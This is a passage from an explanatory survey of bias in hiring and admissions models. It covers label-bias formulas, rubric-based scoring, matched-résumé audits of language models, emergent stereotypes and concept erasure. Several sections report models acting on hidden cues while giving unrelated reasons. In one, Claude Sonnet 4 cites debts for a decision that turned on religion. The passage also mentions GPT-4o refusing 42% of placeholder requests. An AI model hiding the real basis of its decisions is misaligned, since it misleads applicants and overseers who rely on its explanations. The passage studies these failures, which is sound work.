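With retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although its training set still contained no male nurses or female professors. A person supplied the information missing from the labels by inspecting the features. As a check, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Deleting those instead gave the same profession accuracy but a lower worst-group accuracy, 62.9%.

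Deleting features after training is an edit, but retraining afterward is a form of steering because the classifier has to learn a new rule without the rejected features.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the procedure and scored it by the share of the possible improvement it achieves:

(accuracy after deletion − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

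For Marks and colleagues' result before retraining, this score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard benchmark for autoencoders, includes a similar score. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used Marks and colleagues' method to map the features that influence a classifier of the same kind, once with a general autoencoder and once with a specialised one. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search for influential features with a form of linear regression and reported comparable performance with much less computation.

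The test was easier because the biographies still contained names and pronouns. Many of the features simply detected these, so scrubbing the text would have removed some of the same information. It is less clear that a person could recognise a feature that combines many weak signs of gender. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's internal values, so nobody could inspect that part.

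### Adding a male advantage to real admissions scores

The labels in the biographies were reliable. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studies what happens when labels are unreliable, using 1,112 real applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Each application included a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and several short essays. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17.

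The researchers treated these scores as the truth and created biased copies. They added a random amount, averaging *b* points, to each man's score and subtracted a similar amount from each woman's. With *b* = 1, a man would score two points higher on average than a woman whom the officers had rated equally. The researchers varied *b* from 0 to 2.5, trained models to predict the biased scores, and selected the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions. They could then use the original scores to check how good the selected applicants were by the officers' standards.

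An OpenAI model converted each type of application document into an embedding, here a list of 250 numbers that summarises the text. A linear model then predicted the score from about 1,000 numbers in all. The researchers left out gender and other explicit demographic information.

The researchers measured bias by using a language model to write a male and a female version of each application. The model changed pronouns, titles, family roles and memberships such as fraternities, and replaced the applicant's name with that of a past applicant from the same country. The bias is the average predicted score for the male versions minus the average for the female versions.

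### The label-bias formula

Isley and colleagues derived a formula for how much of the bias in the labels reaches the model. Let *R* be the representation of an application, *Y* its original score and *B* the bias added to it, which averages *βₘ* for men and *β𝒻* for women. Let *p(R)* be the probability, given the representation, that the applicant is a man. If *B* depends only on gender and not on anything else in the application, the best possible prediction of the biased score is

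E[Y + B | R] = E[Y | R] + βₘ · p(R) + β𝒻 · (1 − p(R))

= E[Y | R] + β𝒻 + (βₘ − β𝒻) · p(R).

Now subtract the prediction for the female version of each application from the prediction for the male version, and average over all applicants. The term *β𝒻* cancels, which leaves

bias = baseline + (βₘ − β𝒻) · Δp.

The baseline is the bias of a model trained on the original scores, and *Δp* is how much the swap changes the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. In the experiment, *βₘ* is *b* and *β𝒻* is −*b*, so

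bias = baseline + 2b · Δp.

Isley and colleagues estimated *Δp* at 0.91 and the baseline at −0.64 ± 0.56. With *b* = 1, the bias is −0.64 + 2 × 1 × 0.91, or about 1.18 points in favour of men. This figure is quite uncertain because the baseline is. In the first version of the paper, they estimated *Δp* at 0.912 and the baseline at −0.67, which gives a bias of 1.15.

The formula separates the unfairness of the labels from the model's ability to detect gender. If a representation contained no information about the swap, *Δp* would be zero and the added bias would not affect this measure. With a different embedding model, *Δp* was 0.67, so the added bias had a smaller effect.

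The negative baseline means that a model trained on the original scores favoured the female version of an application. Isley and colleagues think this happened because the embeddings missed some relevant information that was associated with gender. For example, if women had more experience of public service and the embeddings did not record it well, the model would use signs that an applicant was a woman as a substitute. They do not think the officers were biased against men, because after adjusting for the officers' criteria, men's scores were 0.17 points higher than women's, a difference that was not statistically significant.

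The same mechanism could explain why Amazon's résumé tool penalised the word "women's". The usual explanation is that the tool copied past discrimination, but Isley and colleagues point out that a model could also learn this penalty if it lacked enough job-relevant information. The cause affects the remedy, because biased labels are a reason to remove information about gender, while missing qualifications are a reason to add information about skills.

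The two biases can also cancel out. With *b* at about 0.35, the formula gives a bias of zero, even though the labels favour men by 0.7 points. An employer who compared male and female versions of each application would find no bias.

### Redaction, averaging and orthogonalisation

Without correction, the share of women among selected applicants fell steeply as *b* rose, and was effectively zero at 2.5. The average original score of those selected also fell, because the model replaced higher-scoring women with lower-scoring men. Isley and colleagues compared several ways to prevent this.

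Redaction replaces signs of gender with neutral words, such as "she" with "they", before the embedding model reads the text. The male and female versions then become identical, so the measured bias has to be zero. But the redacted text still reveals gender. A model's AUC for predicting gender was 99.6% on the original applications and still 81.3% after redaction. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman, and 50% is chance. A model trained on redacted text can therefore learn to mark women down and still pass a test that changes only names, pronouns and similar cues.

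Averaging, which Isley and colleagues call marginalisation, leaves the training text alone. The model scores both versions of each application, and the final score is a weighted average of the two:

w · (score of male version) + (1 − w) · (score of female version).

This also guarantees a measured bias of zero. It generally worked better than the other corrections that start from embeddings, probably because a model trained on text with names and pronouns ties most of the male advantage to those words, and averaging cancels that part. A model trained on redacted text picks up gender from subtler cues, which remain in the applications it scores.

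However, averaging also removes differences that were compensating for missing information. With equal weights and no male advantage in the labels, averaging would lower the average woman's score by about 0.32 points and raise the average man's by the same amount, assuming the original applications score like the versions that match the applicants' gender. That cancels the baseline of −0.64, which was a proxy for real qualifications. The resulting class had fewer women and lower scores than the one the best method produced.

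Orthogonalisation adjusts the embeddings so that each number in them is uncorrelated with gender. Complete independence from gender would force equal selection rates, and even partial independence pushes a model towards equal rates, which penalises whichever group has stronger applicants. In the experiment, this method left a moderate bias and selected applicants with lower original scores than the best method did.

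### Scoring against 396 criteria

The best method started from a rubric, or list of criteria, instead of an embedding. Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff to identify 396 criteria that the officers considered relevant. A language model, GPT-5 mini, extracted them from each application, and a linear model learned how to weight them. Transcripts supplied 335 of the criteria, such as grades in particular subjects, while 39 came from letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés.

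This is steering in the broad sense, because the developer restricts what the model can learn to combinations of approved factors. Gender was hard to predict from the criteria, with an AUC of 61.7%. The table summarises the results across the range of male advantage:

| Method | Bias between male and female versions | Share of women selected | Original scores of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
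| Embeddings, no correction | Rises with *b*, to about 1.18 at *b* = 1 | Falls to almost none | Fall as *b* rises |
| Redaction | None, by design | Less balanced than with the rubric | Lower than with the rubric |
| Averaging | None, by design | Substantially lower than with the rubric | Much lower than with the rubric |
| Orthogonalisation | Moderate | Less balanced than with the rubric | Lower than with the rubric |
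| Rubric | Almost none | Most balanced | Highest |

The researchers also trained models on the rubric and the embeddings together. These predicted the biased scores more accurately than models trained on the rubric alone, but the original scores less accurately, so the embeddings mostly helped the models reproduce the bias.

The comparison favours the rubric because the researchers based it on the guide that officers used to produce the scores, revised it when early models disagreed with the officers, and then judged each method by those same scores. On undergraduate and graduate grades and standardised test results, the rubric was competitive but not always best. The researchers also predicted first-year grades in quantitative courses for students who had enrolled in 2024, after adding a similar male advantage. The rubric again selected students with better grades than the embeddings did,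 and changed the gender balance much less. This evidence is stronger because an officer's opinion did not determine the outcome, but it covers only students the programme had admitted.

The pattern also held when the researchers gave the advantage to white applicants. Embeddings predicted race with an AUC of 91.9%, and the models trained on them selected fewer non-white applicants as the advantage grew. With the rubric, the racial balance changed much less.

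### Permitted factors and forbidden ones

A list of forbidden cues can always be extended. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not delete every word associated with gender, and careful redaction by a language model still left an AUC of 81.3%. Decision-makers can often say what they are looking for, even if they cannot say exactly how much each factor should count, so a list of permitted factors can be finite.

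If a developer leaves a cue off the forbidden list, the model can use it to discriminate, whereas leaving a factor off the permitted list usually just loses some accuracy. Isley and colleagues tested the effect of omitting permitted factors by training models on random subsets of the rubric and the other structured information, down to a tenth of the total. Measured bias stayed near zero throughout, while the quality of those selected rose with the number of factors.

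A rubric does not prevent bias from distorting the weights that a model gives to permitted factors. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply, that 60% of the women and 30% of the men have public service experience, and that *b* = 1. Two-thirds of the applicants with this experience are women, so the bias lowers that group's average score by 0.33 points. Of the applicants without it, 64% are men, so the bias raises their average by 0.27 points. A model that considered only this factor would therefore undervalue public service by about 0.6 points. Swapping names and pronouns would not reveal the problem, because the model would score a man and a woman with the same record equally.

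Isley and colleagues produced a similar failure by rewarding applicants who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric included these subjects, so the model learned to overvalue them. It still showed almost no bias between male and female versions and selected more women than the embeddings did. But as the reward grew, the original scores of the selected applicants fell, eventually below those of applicants selected with the embeddings.

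A rubric protects strongly against disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. It protects less against disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms a group without a job-related need. It also doesn't settle whether a disputed factor, such as an employment gap, belongs on its list.

The criteria can themselves be biased. Thirty-nine of them came from letters of recommendation, including how strongly the writer endorsed the applicant. Cheng and Mackey cite research showing that such letters describe women as more communal and less assertive than men. A language model that measured the strength of each letter accurately would still pass on any bias in the letters. The extraction can also introduce errors. Most criteria barely changed when the researchers swapped an applicant's gender, but a few shifted detectably, and the researchers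 did not repeat the extraction with another model.

A rubric also takes a lot of work to develop. The researchers reviewed the programme's guidelines, watched officers evaluate applications, took part in committee discussions and manually resolved disagreements between the officers and the language model. An employer might have to repeat much of this work for each type of job.

The male advantage in the experiment was artificial, and its average size was the same for every man. Real bias may fall mainly on certain women, such as mothers, and may depend on details in the application, although the formula assumes it does not. The researchers also had to treat the officers' scores as correct. If the officers had undervalued some kind of experience, a rubric based on their judgement could have left it out, and the experiment would not have counted that as an error.

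Many employers also have less information than this programme did. A company that screens only résumés would lack the transcripts, letters and essays that supplied 388 of the 396 criteria. It could write more criteria for résumés, but no one has tested whether those would identify good employees as well as the full rubric identified strong applicants.

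## Tests of language models with matched résumés

An employer that screens applicants with a general-purpose language model did not train the model, so it cannot correct the labels or rebalance the training data. It can still check whether the model uses a particular cue by submitting the same application twice, changing only the signs of group membership, and comparing the decisions. Economists developed this matched-résumé test, also called a correspondence experiment or audit study, to detect discrimination by human employers.

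### How the test works

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés that had distinctively Black or White names. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 2.1 points, or 1.6 when they compared similar jobs at the same employer.

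A human recruiter who received two identical résumés would notice. A language model retains nothing between separate requests, so researchers can submit exactly the same profile under both names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* did this with 24,024 pairs of profiles for each of fourteen models. Only the pairs in which the two names lead to different answers reveal a gap. If the model accepts only the White-named applicant in *b* pairs and only the Black-named applicant in *c* pairs, out of *n* in total, the gap is

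(b − c) / n.

McNemar's test, a standard check on whether such a gap could be due to chance, uses the statistic

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, which gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. The test statistic was about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty.

The gap is a net figure, so it can understate how often names change decisions. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the two names led to different decisions in 3,643 pairs (15% of the total). The gap was only 3.0 points in favour of Black names, which implies that about 2,180 pairs went one way and 1,460 the other. A model with no gap could still reverse its decision on many applicants when their names change.

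Because matched résumés list the same qualifications, differences in merit cannot explain why a model treats them differently. But a name conveys education, income and citizenship as well as race or gender, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. Researchers can use many names so that the associations of any single one matter less. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, used 500 names for each combination of race and gender. Using many names does not remove an association, such as one with income, that most of a group's names share.

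A model may also fail to recognise the group that an application is meant to signal. Keita and colleagues checked this with applications that listed affiliations and languages as well as names. Four models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions in at least 98.5% of answers, but the White versions in only 8%. This was mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A test of racial bias may therefore compare an applicant whose group is obvious to the model with one whose group is unclear.

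Finally, the test covers only the cues the experimenter changes. A model that ignored names but used subtler signs of gender, like those left in Isley and colleagues' redacted applications, would pass a test that changed only names.

### Higher scores for women, higher pay for men

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models in the role of hiring manager, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. The models are old because the paper is based on a 2024 master's thesis. The researchers paired 120 real résumés with common male and female names, and separately with gender-neutral names followed by pronouns. In separate requests, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them.

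Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely, in relative terms, to be hired than men with the same résumé. The models also tended to rate women as more qualified. But all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The largest gap was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for each dollar it offered men, although its gap across all industries was under 3 cents. The models answered each question without seeing their other answers, so the lower pay was not a response to the higher chance of being hired.

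Keita and colleagues tested salary estimates on a larger scale. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Each model did this once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert. The male versions received higher estimates on average in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%.

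Besides names and pronouns, those versions differed in their adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers therefore repeated the test on 300 résumés and four models, using the same descriptions for both genders. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they acted as ordinary recruiters, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

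### The Japanese study

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked whether the preference for women would persist in Japan, where women hold only about 11% of management positions. They used a language model to rewrite 60 American finance and healthcare résumés in the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under twelve male and twelve female first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models, prompted in Japanese, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Two possible jobs per résumé and three experimental conditions brought the total to 43,200 requests.

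Women scored 0.16 points higher on average. The effect size *d* (the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences) was 0.38 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3 and a statistically insignificant 0.07 for Llama 3.3 70B. Women also scored 0.14 points higher on "Japanese workplace cultural fit".

In the second condition, the prompt told the model to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. Women still scored 0.14 points higher. The small change was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.07 points to an increase of 0.02. The instruction may have had some effect but did not remove the preference. The researchers tried only one wording.

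Other attempts at prompting have had similar results. Gerszberg and colleagues found that neither asking models to explain their answers nor reminding them of the company's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion reliably reduced the differences. Asking for an explanation also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple anti-bias instructions failed once the prompt included realistic details about the company, and Nguyen and Tan (2025) found that several prompting strategies also failed.

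In the third condition, a separate filtering program replaced each name with a placeholder, and the preference for women disappeared. The name was the only difference between the male and female versions, so removing it guaranteed this result. The result shows that the filter detected every name, but not that removing names would be enough for real résumés. The filter also caused GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that contained a placeholder.

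Comparing identical texts measured the noise in the model's scores. Although the researchers used the setting meant to make answers repeatable, 17% of the identical pairs received different scores. A single pair of résumés is therefore weak evidence about a model's bias.

### Why the studies disagree

Not every test has found a preference for women. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which are used to rank résumés by how close their embeddings are to that of the job description. The models favoured female names in only 11.1% of the tests. This figure is a share of tests, not applicants, so it cannot be compared directly with a gap in callback rates.

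| Study | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | Women favoured in 11.1% of tests |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | Yes or no to a callback | Men ahead by 1.9 points |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | Twelve later models | Yes or no to a callback | Women ahead by 0.2 to 5.8 points in ten, no clear gap in two |
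| Gerszberg and colleagues | Seven older models | Hire or not | Women 14% more likely to be hired |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | The same seven | Set pay | Men ahead in most models |
| Keita and colleagues | Five models | Estimate salary | Men ahead by 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Five newer models | Score from 1 to 10 | Women ahead by 0.16 points |

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which used the same prompt for every model, provides the best evidence that a model's age matters. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White and male names. No later model significantly favoured either, and most had gaps in the opposite direction. But GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so something other than its age may explain the difference. The older models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested mostly preferred women for the job. Hoffstedde and colleagues also cite the JobFair benchmark, in which GPT-3.5,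 unlike the similarly named GPT-3.5-turbo, was biased against men in all three industries tested.

The task explains more of the variation in results. The models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested favoured women or men depending on the question, even with the same résumés and names. One possible reason is that models answer a salary question by predicting what people actually earn, and women earn less on average in their training data, but answer a hiring question by judging who deserves the job. The task of embedding models differs even more, because they only measure how similar two texts are.

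A popular explanation for the newer models' results is that post-training may overcorrect for older prejudices. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions and avoids offensive answers. Bone and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing ten models before and after post-training. Each model chose between two candidates for a job, and the researchers varied the race, gender and age of one of them. Each version of each model made 121,600 choices.

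After post-training, the models were 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to choose Black or female candidates. A few models accounted for most of this shift. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 had disadvantaged Black candidates by about 7 points before post-training and hardly did so afterwards. Without these two, the average shift for race was close to zero. Without one outlier, the shift for gender fell from 1.1 to 0.5 points but remained statistically significant. Post-training can evidently reverse a model's bias, but it does not explain the preference for women and Black candidates in general.

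Post-training had a more consistent effect on how the models treated age. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to candidates over 45, and the average shift was 3.6 points against them. Post-training also improved the models' decisions in one respect, by making them rely more on skills and work history. The models agreed more with one another afterwards. The share of candidates whom at least nine of the ten would usually reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. After post-training, this share was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

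The studies therefore do not support a general claim that language models favour women or men. Employers need to test the model they use on the question they will ask it. A fixed correction in favour of one group could remove a gap in salary estimates but widen one in interview decisions.

### Finding cues that nobody listed

All these tests begin with a cue that the researchers already suspected, so a test of names and pronouns will not reveal that a model favours people who speak Spanish. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for "unverbalized biases", which are factors that change a model's decisions but that the model does not cite as reasons in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer).

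The hiring task used 1,336 résumés, and each model had to say whether to interview the candidate for a software engineering job. A program sorted the résumés into ten groups by similarity and picked three from each. A language model read these 30 résumés, without seeing any decisions, and proposed concepts that might influence a recruiter. It also wrote instructions for adding each concept to a résumé, removing it, and recognising it in written reasoning.

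The system then made two versions of each résumé, one with the concept and one without. To vary gender, for example, it might change "He/him" to "She/her" or "Neil" to "Neila". Another language model checked whether the edits had changed anything else, and this check eliminated 42% of the candidate concepts. The system also dropped any concept that the tested model cited as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.

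Testing started with 20 résumés from each group and doubled at each stage. The researchers dropped a concept if the model cited it in more than 30% of the pairs in which the decision changed, and applied McNemar's test to the remaining concepts. They stopped testing a concept early if the evidence was very strong or if it had almost no chance of reaching significance, which cut the cost by about a third.

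When many concepts are tested, some harmless ones will appear to matter by chance, so the researchers divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts tested. With 50 concepts, each would need a p-value below 0.1%. A gap of 3 percentage points among 1,336 résumés means that about 40 more decisions changed in one direction than in the other. If 100 decisions change in total, split 70 to 30, the gap easily passes the stricter threshold. If 200 change, split 120 to 80, the p-value is about 0.6%, which would be low enough for a single test but not for one of 50. The method is therefore likely to miss some real biases.

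The table shows the hiring gaps it found, in percentage points. A range means several versions of the same concept passed the test.

| Model | In favour of women | In favour of Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
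| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish-speaking candidates by 4.0 points, although the job description did not mention languages. Every gender gap favoured women, and every racial gap favoured Black candidates. The confidence intervals for about a third of the biases detected across all tasks include zero, so the size of any single gap is uncertain.

A dash does not mean that the model was fair. Grok often discussed applicants' demographics openly, so the filter removed concepts that might still have influenced its decisions. Grok mentioned one racial concept in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, and GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. The filter can also count a mention as a reason, as when Grok noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

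The same method found other cues in loan applications, including fluent English and a formal tone. In one pair that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was the applicant's debts, and its explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion, so anyone who read only the explanations would find an ordinary financial reason for each decision.

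To check the system, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise particular concepts, and in some cases to hide that it was doing so. The system detected 85% of the hidden biases and correctly excluded all those that the model stated openly.

Most steering methods need someone to name the unwanted cue or label it in a validation set. This kind of search can find such cues, and a developer can then steer the model away from them. But the search covers only the concepts a language model proposes, and it tests them one at a time. It could miss a model that inferred gender from 25 weak signs, none of which changed many decisions alone. It also cannot determine whether a cue such as fluent English is legitimate for a particular job.

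### Stereotypes about invented groups

A model can also acquire an unwanted cue while in use after training. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models the role of a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents belonged to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a job and one applicant from each group. It chose one applicant, learned whether the hire had succeeded, and earned a point if so. In the main experiment, every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, so group membership made no difference.

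The jobs fell into four categories, such as one for doctors and teachers and another for janitors and cashiers. The researchers measured how far each group ended up in its own category with

S = 2 − average over groups of H(p),

where *p* is the distribution of a group's hires across the four categories and *H* is its entropy in bits, a measure of how evenly they are spread. A group spread equally over all four has an entropy of 2 and adds nothing to segregation. If every group works in only one category, the entropies are zero and the score is 2. Random choices score about 0.25, because ten or so hires per group rarely divide evenly.

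People who played the same game scored 0.84. The leading models averaged 1.39, about 65% higher, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. The models had no stereotypes about these groups at the start, and scores based only on their first choices, made before any feedback, were all below the random baseline. Newer and larger models generally segregated more than older ones, despite doing better on standard bias tests made up of isolated questions. The published version includes models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*.

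Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) had already proposed an explanation of how people can form inaccurate stereotypes, in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*. A decision-maker who sticks with what has worked may never collect the evidence that would correct a false impression.

This can happen even with careful reasoning. Suppose a consultant thinks there is a 90% chance that members of a given group succeed as doctors 90% of the time, and a 10% chance that they succeed only half the time. Before any hires, the expected success rate is 86% for every group. If the first Aima doctor fails, the estimate for the Aima falls to 76%. If a Reku doctor then succeeds, the estimate for the Reku rises to 88%. The consultant hires another Reku, who will probably succeed too, and has no reason to try the Aima again. The consultant loses nothing by this, because the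 groups are equally good.

After a few rounds, the record fits two conclusions. Either the groups are equal and one Aima was unlucky, or the Aima make poor doctors. A tendency to favour the second on so little evidence is an inductive bias, because the data fit both. The model learns within the conversation without any change to its weights, but its earlier training produced this tendency. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, quotes the researchers' explanation that better models "draw more precise inferences about past outcomes". Removing existing stereotypes from the training data would not prevent this one, because the groups did not exist before the experiment.

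Wu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the segregation. One told the model to be fair, another described it as an assistant that values equality and fairness, and a third described the city as valuing diversity. These sometimes helped, but much less than a fourth approach, which offered a bonus for variety:

1 / (1 + number of people from that group already hired in that job category).

In the example, suppose that three Reku doctors have succeeded and one Aima doctor has failed. The expected success rate for the Reku is now about 89% and their bonus is 0.25, so another Reku is worth 1.14 points on average. An Aima is worth 0.76 plus a bonus of 0.5, or 1.26, and someone from either untried group is worth 1.86. The Reku, formerly the consultant's favourite, now come last. With this bonus, all the models except Gemini segregated less than random choice would, and less than people offered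 the same bonus.

The bonus probably worked because it changed which choice earned the most, whereas the fairness instructions left the original reward unchanged. If the groups really do differ, the bonus penalises correct choices. Someone also has to name the groups and decide that variety among them is desirable.

More exploration would also help the model find real differences. In another experiment, each group had a 90% success rate in one job category and between 75% and 85% in the others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Doubling the number of rounds made no significant difference.

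Information about individuals also reduced segregation. In a version about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the segregation score by 0.70 on average, while hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Real résumés contain much more relevant information than a group name, so the main experiment probably exaggerates how strongly a screening model would segregate applicants. Employers also learn slowly whether a hire has worked out, and most screening tools make each decision without the results of earlier ones. The risk is greater for a system that uses the results of past hires to adjust its choices.

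## Experiments that edit a model's internal representation of race and gender

A recruiter can tell a language model to ignore an applicant's gender but can't be sure that it will. Someone with access to the model's internals can instead try to find where it represents gender and remove that information. These edits are made after training, so they test the idea behind steering but are not a form of steering themselves.

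### Finding and removing a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,048 numbers. Gender often corresponds to a weighted combination of these numbers, but rarely to a single one. An activation direction is a line in the space of activations along which a concept such as gender varies.

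The simplest way to find one is to run the model on texts about men and on similar texts about women, average the activations for each group, and subtract. If *r₊* and *r₋* are the two averages, the direction, scaled to a length of 1, is

u = (r₊ − r₋) / ‖r₊ − r₋‖.

For a new activation *v*, the projection *v·u* measures how far *v* lies along that direction. An editor can delete this component,

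v′ = v − (v·u)u,

or move it to the midpoint between the two groups,

b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The second version is a form of affine concept editing, a method from Marshall and colleagues (2025).

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 5) for men and (2, 1) for women. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The average projection is 7 for men and 2 for women, and the midpoint *b* is 4.5. Now take one résumé under two names:

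| | With a man's name | With a woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (4, 7) | (1, 3) |
| Direction deleted | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Moved to the midpoint | (1.9, 4.2) | (1.9, 4.2) |

If a later layer recommends an interview whenever the second number is at least 4, the unedited model recommends interviewing the man but not the woman. After deletion, the model rejects both, and after the midpoint edit, it recommends interviewing both. The model would also reject most other applicants after deletion, because with equal numbers of men and women, deletion lowers the average second number from 3 to −0.6. The midpoint edit leaves the average at 3.

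The two versions match exactly here because changing the name moved the activation only along *u*. In a real model, changing the name moves each activation slightly differently, so some difference usually remains.

### What LEACE guarantees

Concept erasure means altering a model's internal values so that a classifier can no longer read a given concept from them. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that erasure succeeds against all linear classifiers if and only if every group has the same average activation. Success here means that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than giving everyone the same answer, for cross-entropy and any other convex loss function.

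Both edits in the example meet this condition. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, meets it with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where *μ* is the overall average activation. The matrix *W* transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part associated with the concept, and *W⁺* reverses the transformation.

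Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's embeddings of the *Bias in Bios* biographies. Linear classifiers could then do no better than chance at identifying gender. Within an occupation, the typical gap between the shares of men and women classified correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy at predicting occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the occupation classifier to the edited embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158.

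The gap came back even though the refitted classifier was linear, because LEACE equalises averages over all men and all women, which does not necessarily equalise them within each occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that the two kinds of equality conflict whenever the label and the sensitive attribute are associated.

Suppose that 80% of the men in a dataset are surgeons and 20% are nurses, and that the shares are reversed for women. After LEACE, any linear score has the same average for men and women. If male and female surgeons also shared an average score of *S*, and male and female nurses an average of *N*, then

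0.8S + 0.2N = 0.2S + 0.8N.

This is true only if *S* = *N*, and then the score cannot separate surgeons from nurses. A linear score that still separates the occupations must therefore differ between men and women in at least one of them.

In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA photographs, He and colleagues found such leftover information in all four image models they examined. They propose a version of LEACE that equalises averages among examples with the same label. Like equalized odds, this version would be only as fair as the recorded outcomes. They also note that LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit the edit.

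Non-linear traces can also remain. Suppose an edited value is 0 for every woman, −1 for half the men and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from the value, but checking whether it is zero reveals everyone's gender. The later layers of a language model are non-linear and could learn this check. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data arose. Earlier attempts at non-linear erasure worked against one family of classifiers but not against others.

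### Nguyen and Tan's race subspaces

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, compared prompting with editing in two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. They invented applicants for 20 universities and 40 jobs. Each job applicant had a randomly chosen amount of experience, a degree, a number of referrals, and a name suggesting an Asian, Black, Latino or White person. The models answered yes or no for each applicant.

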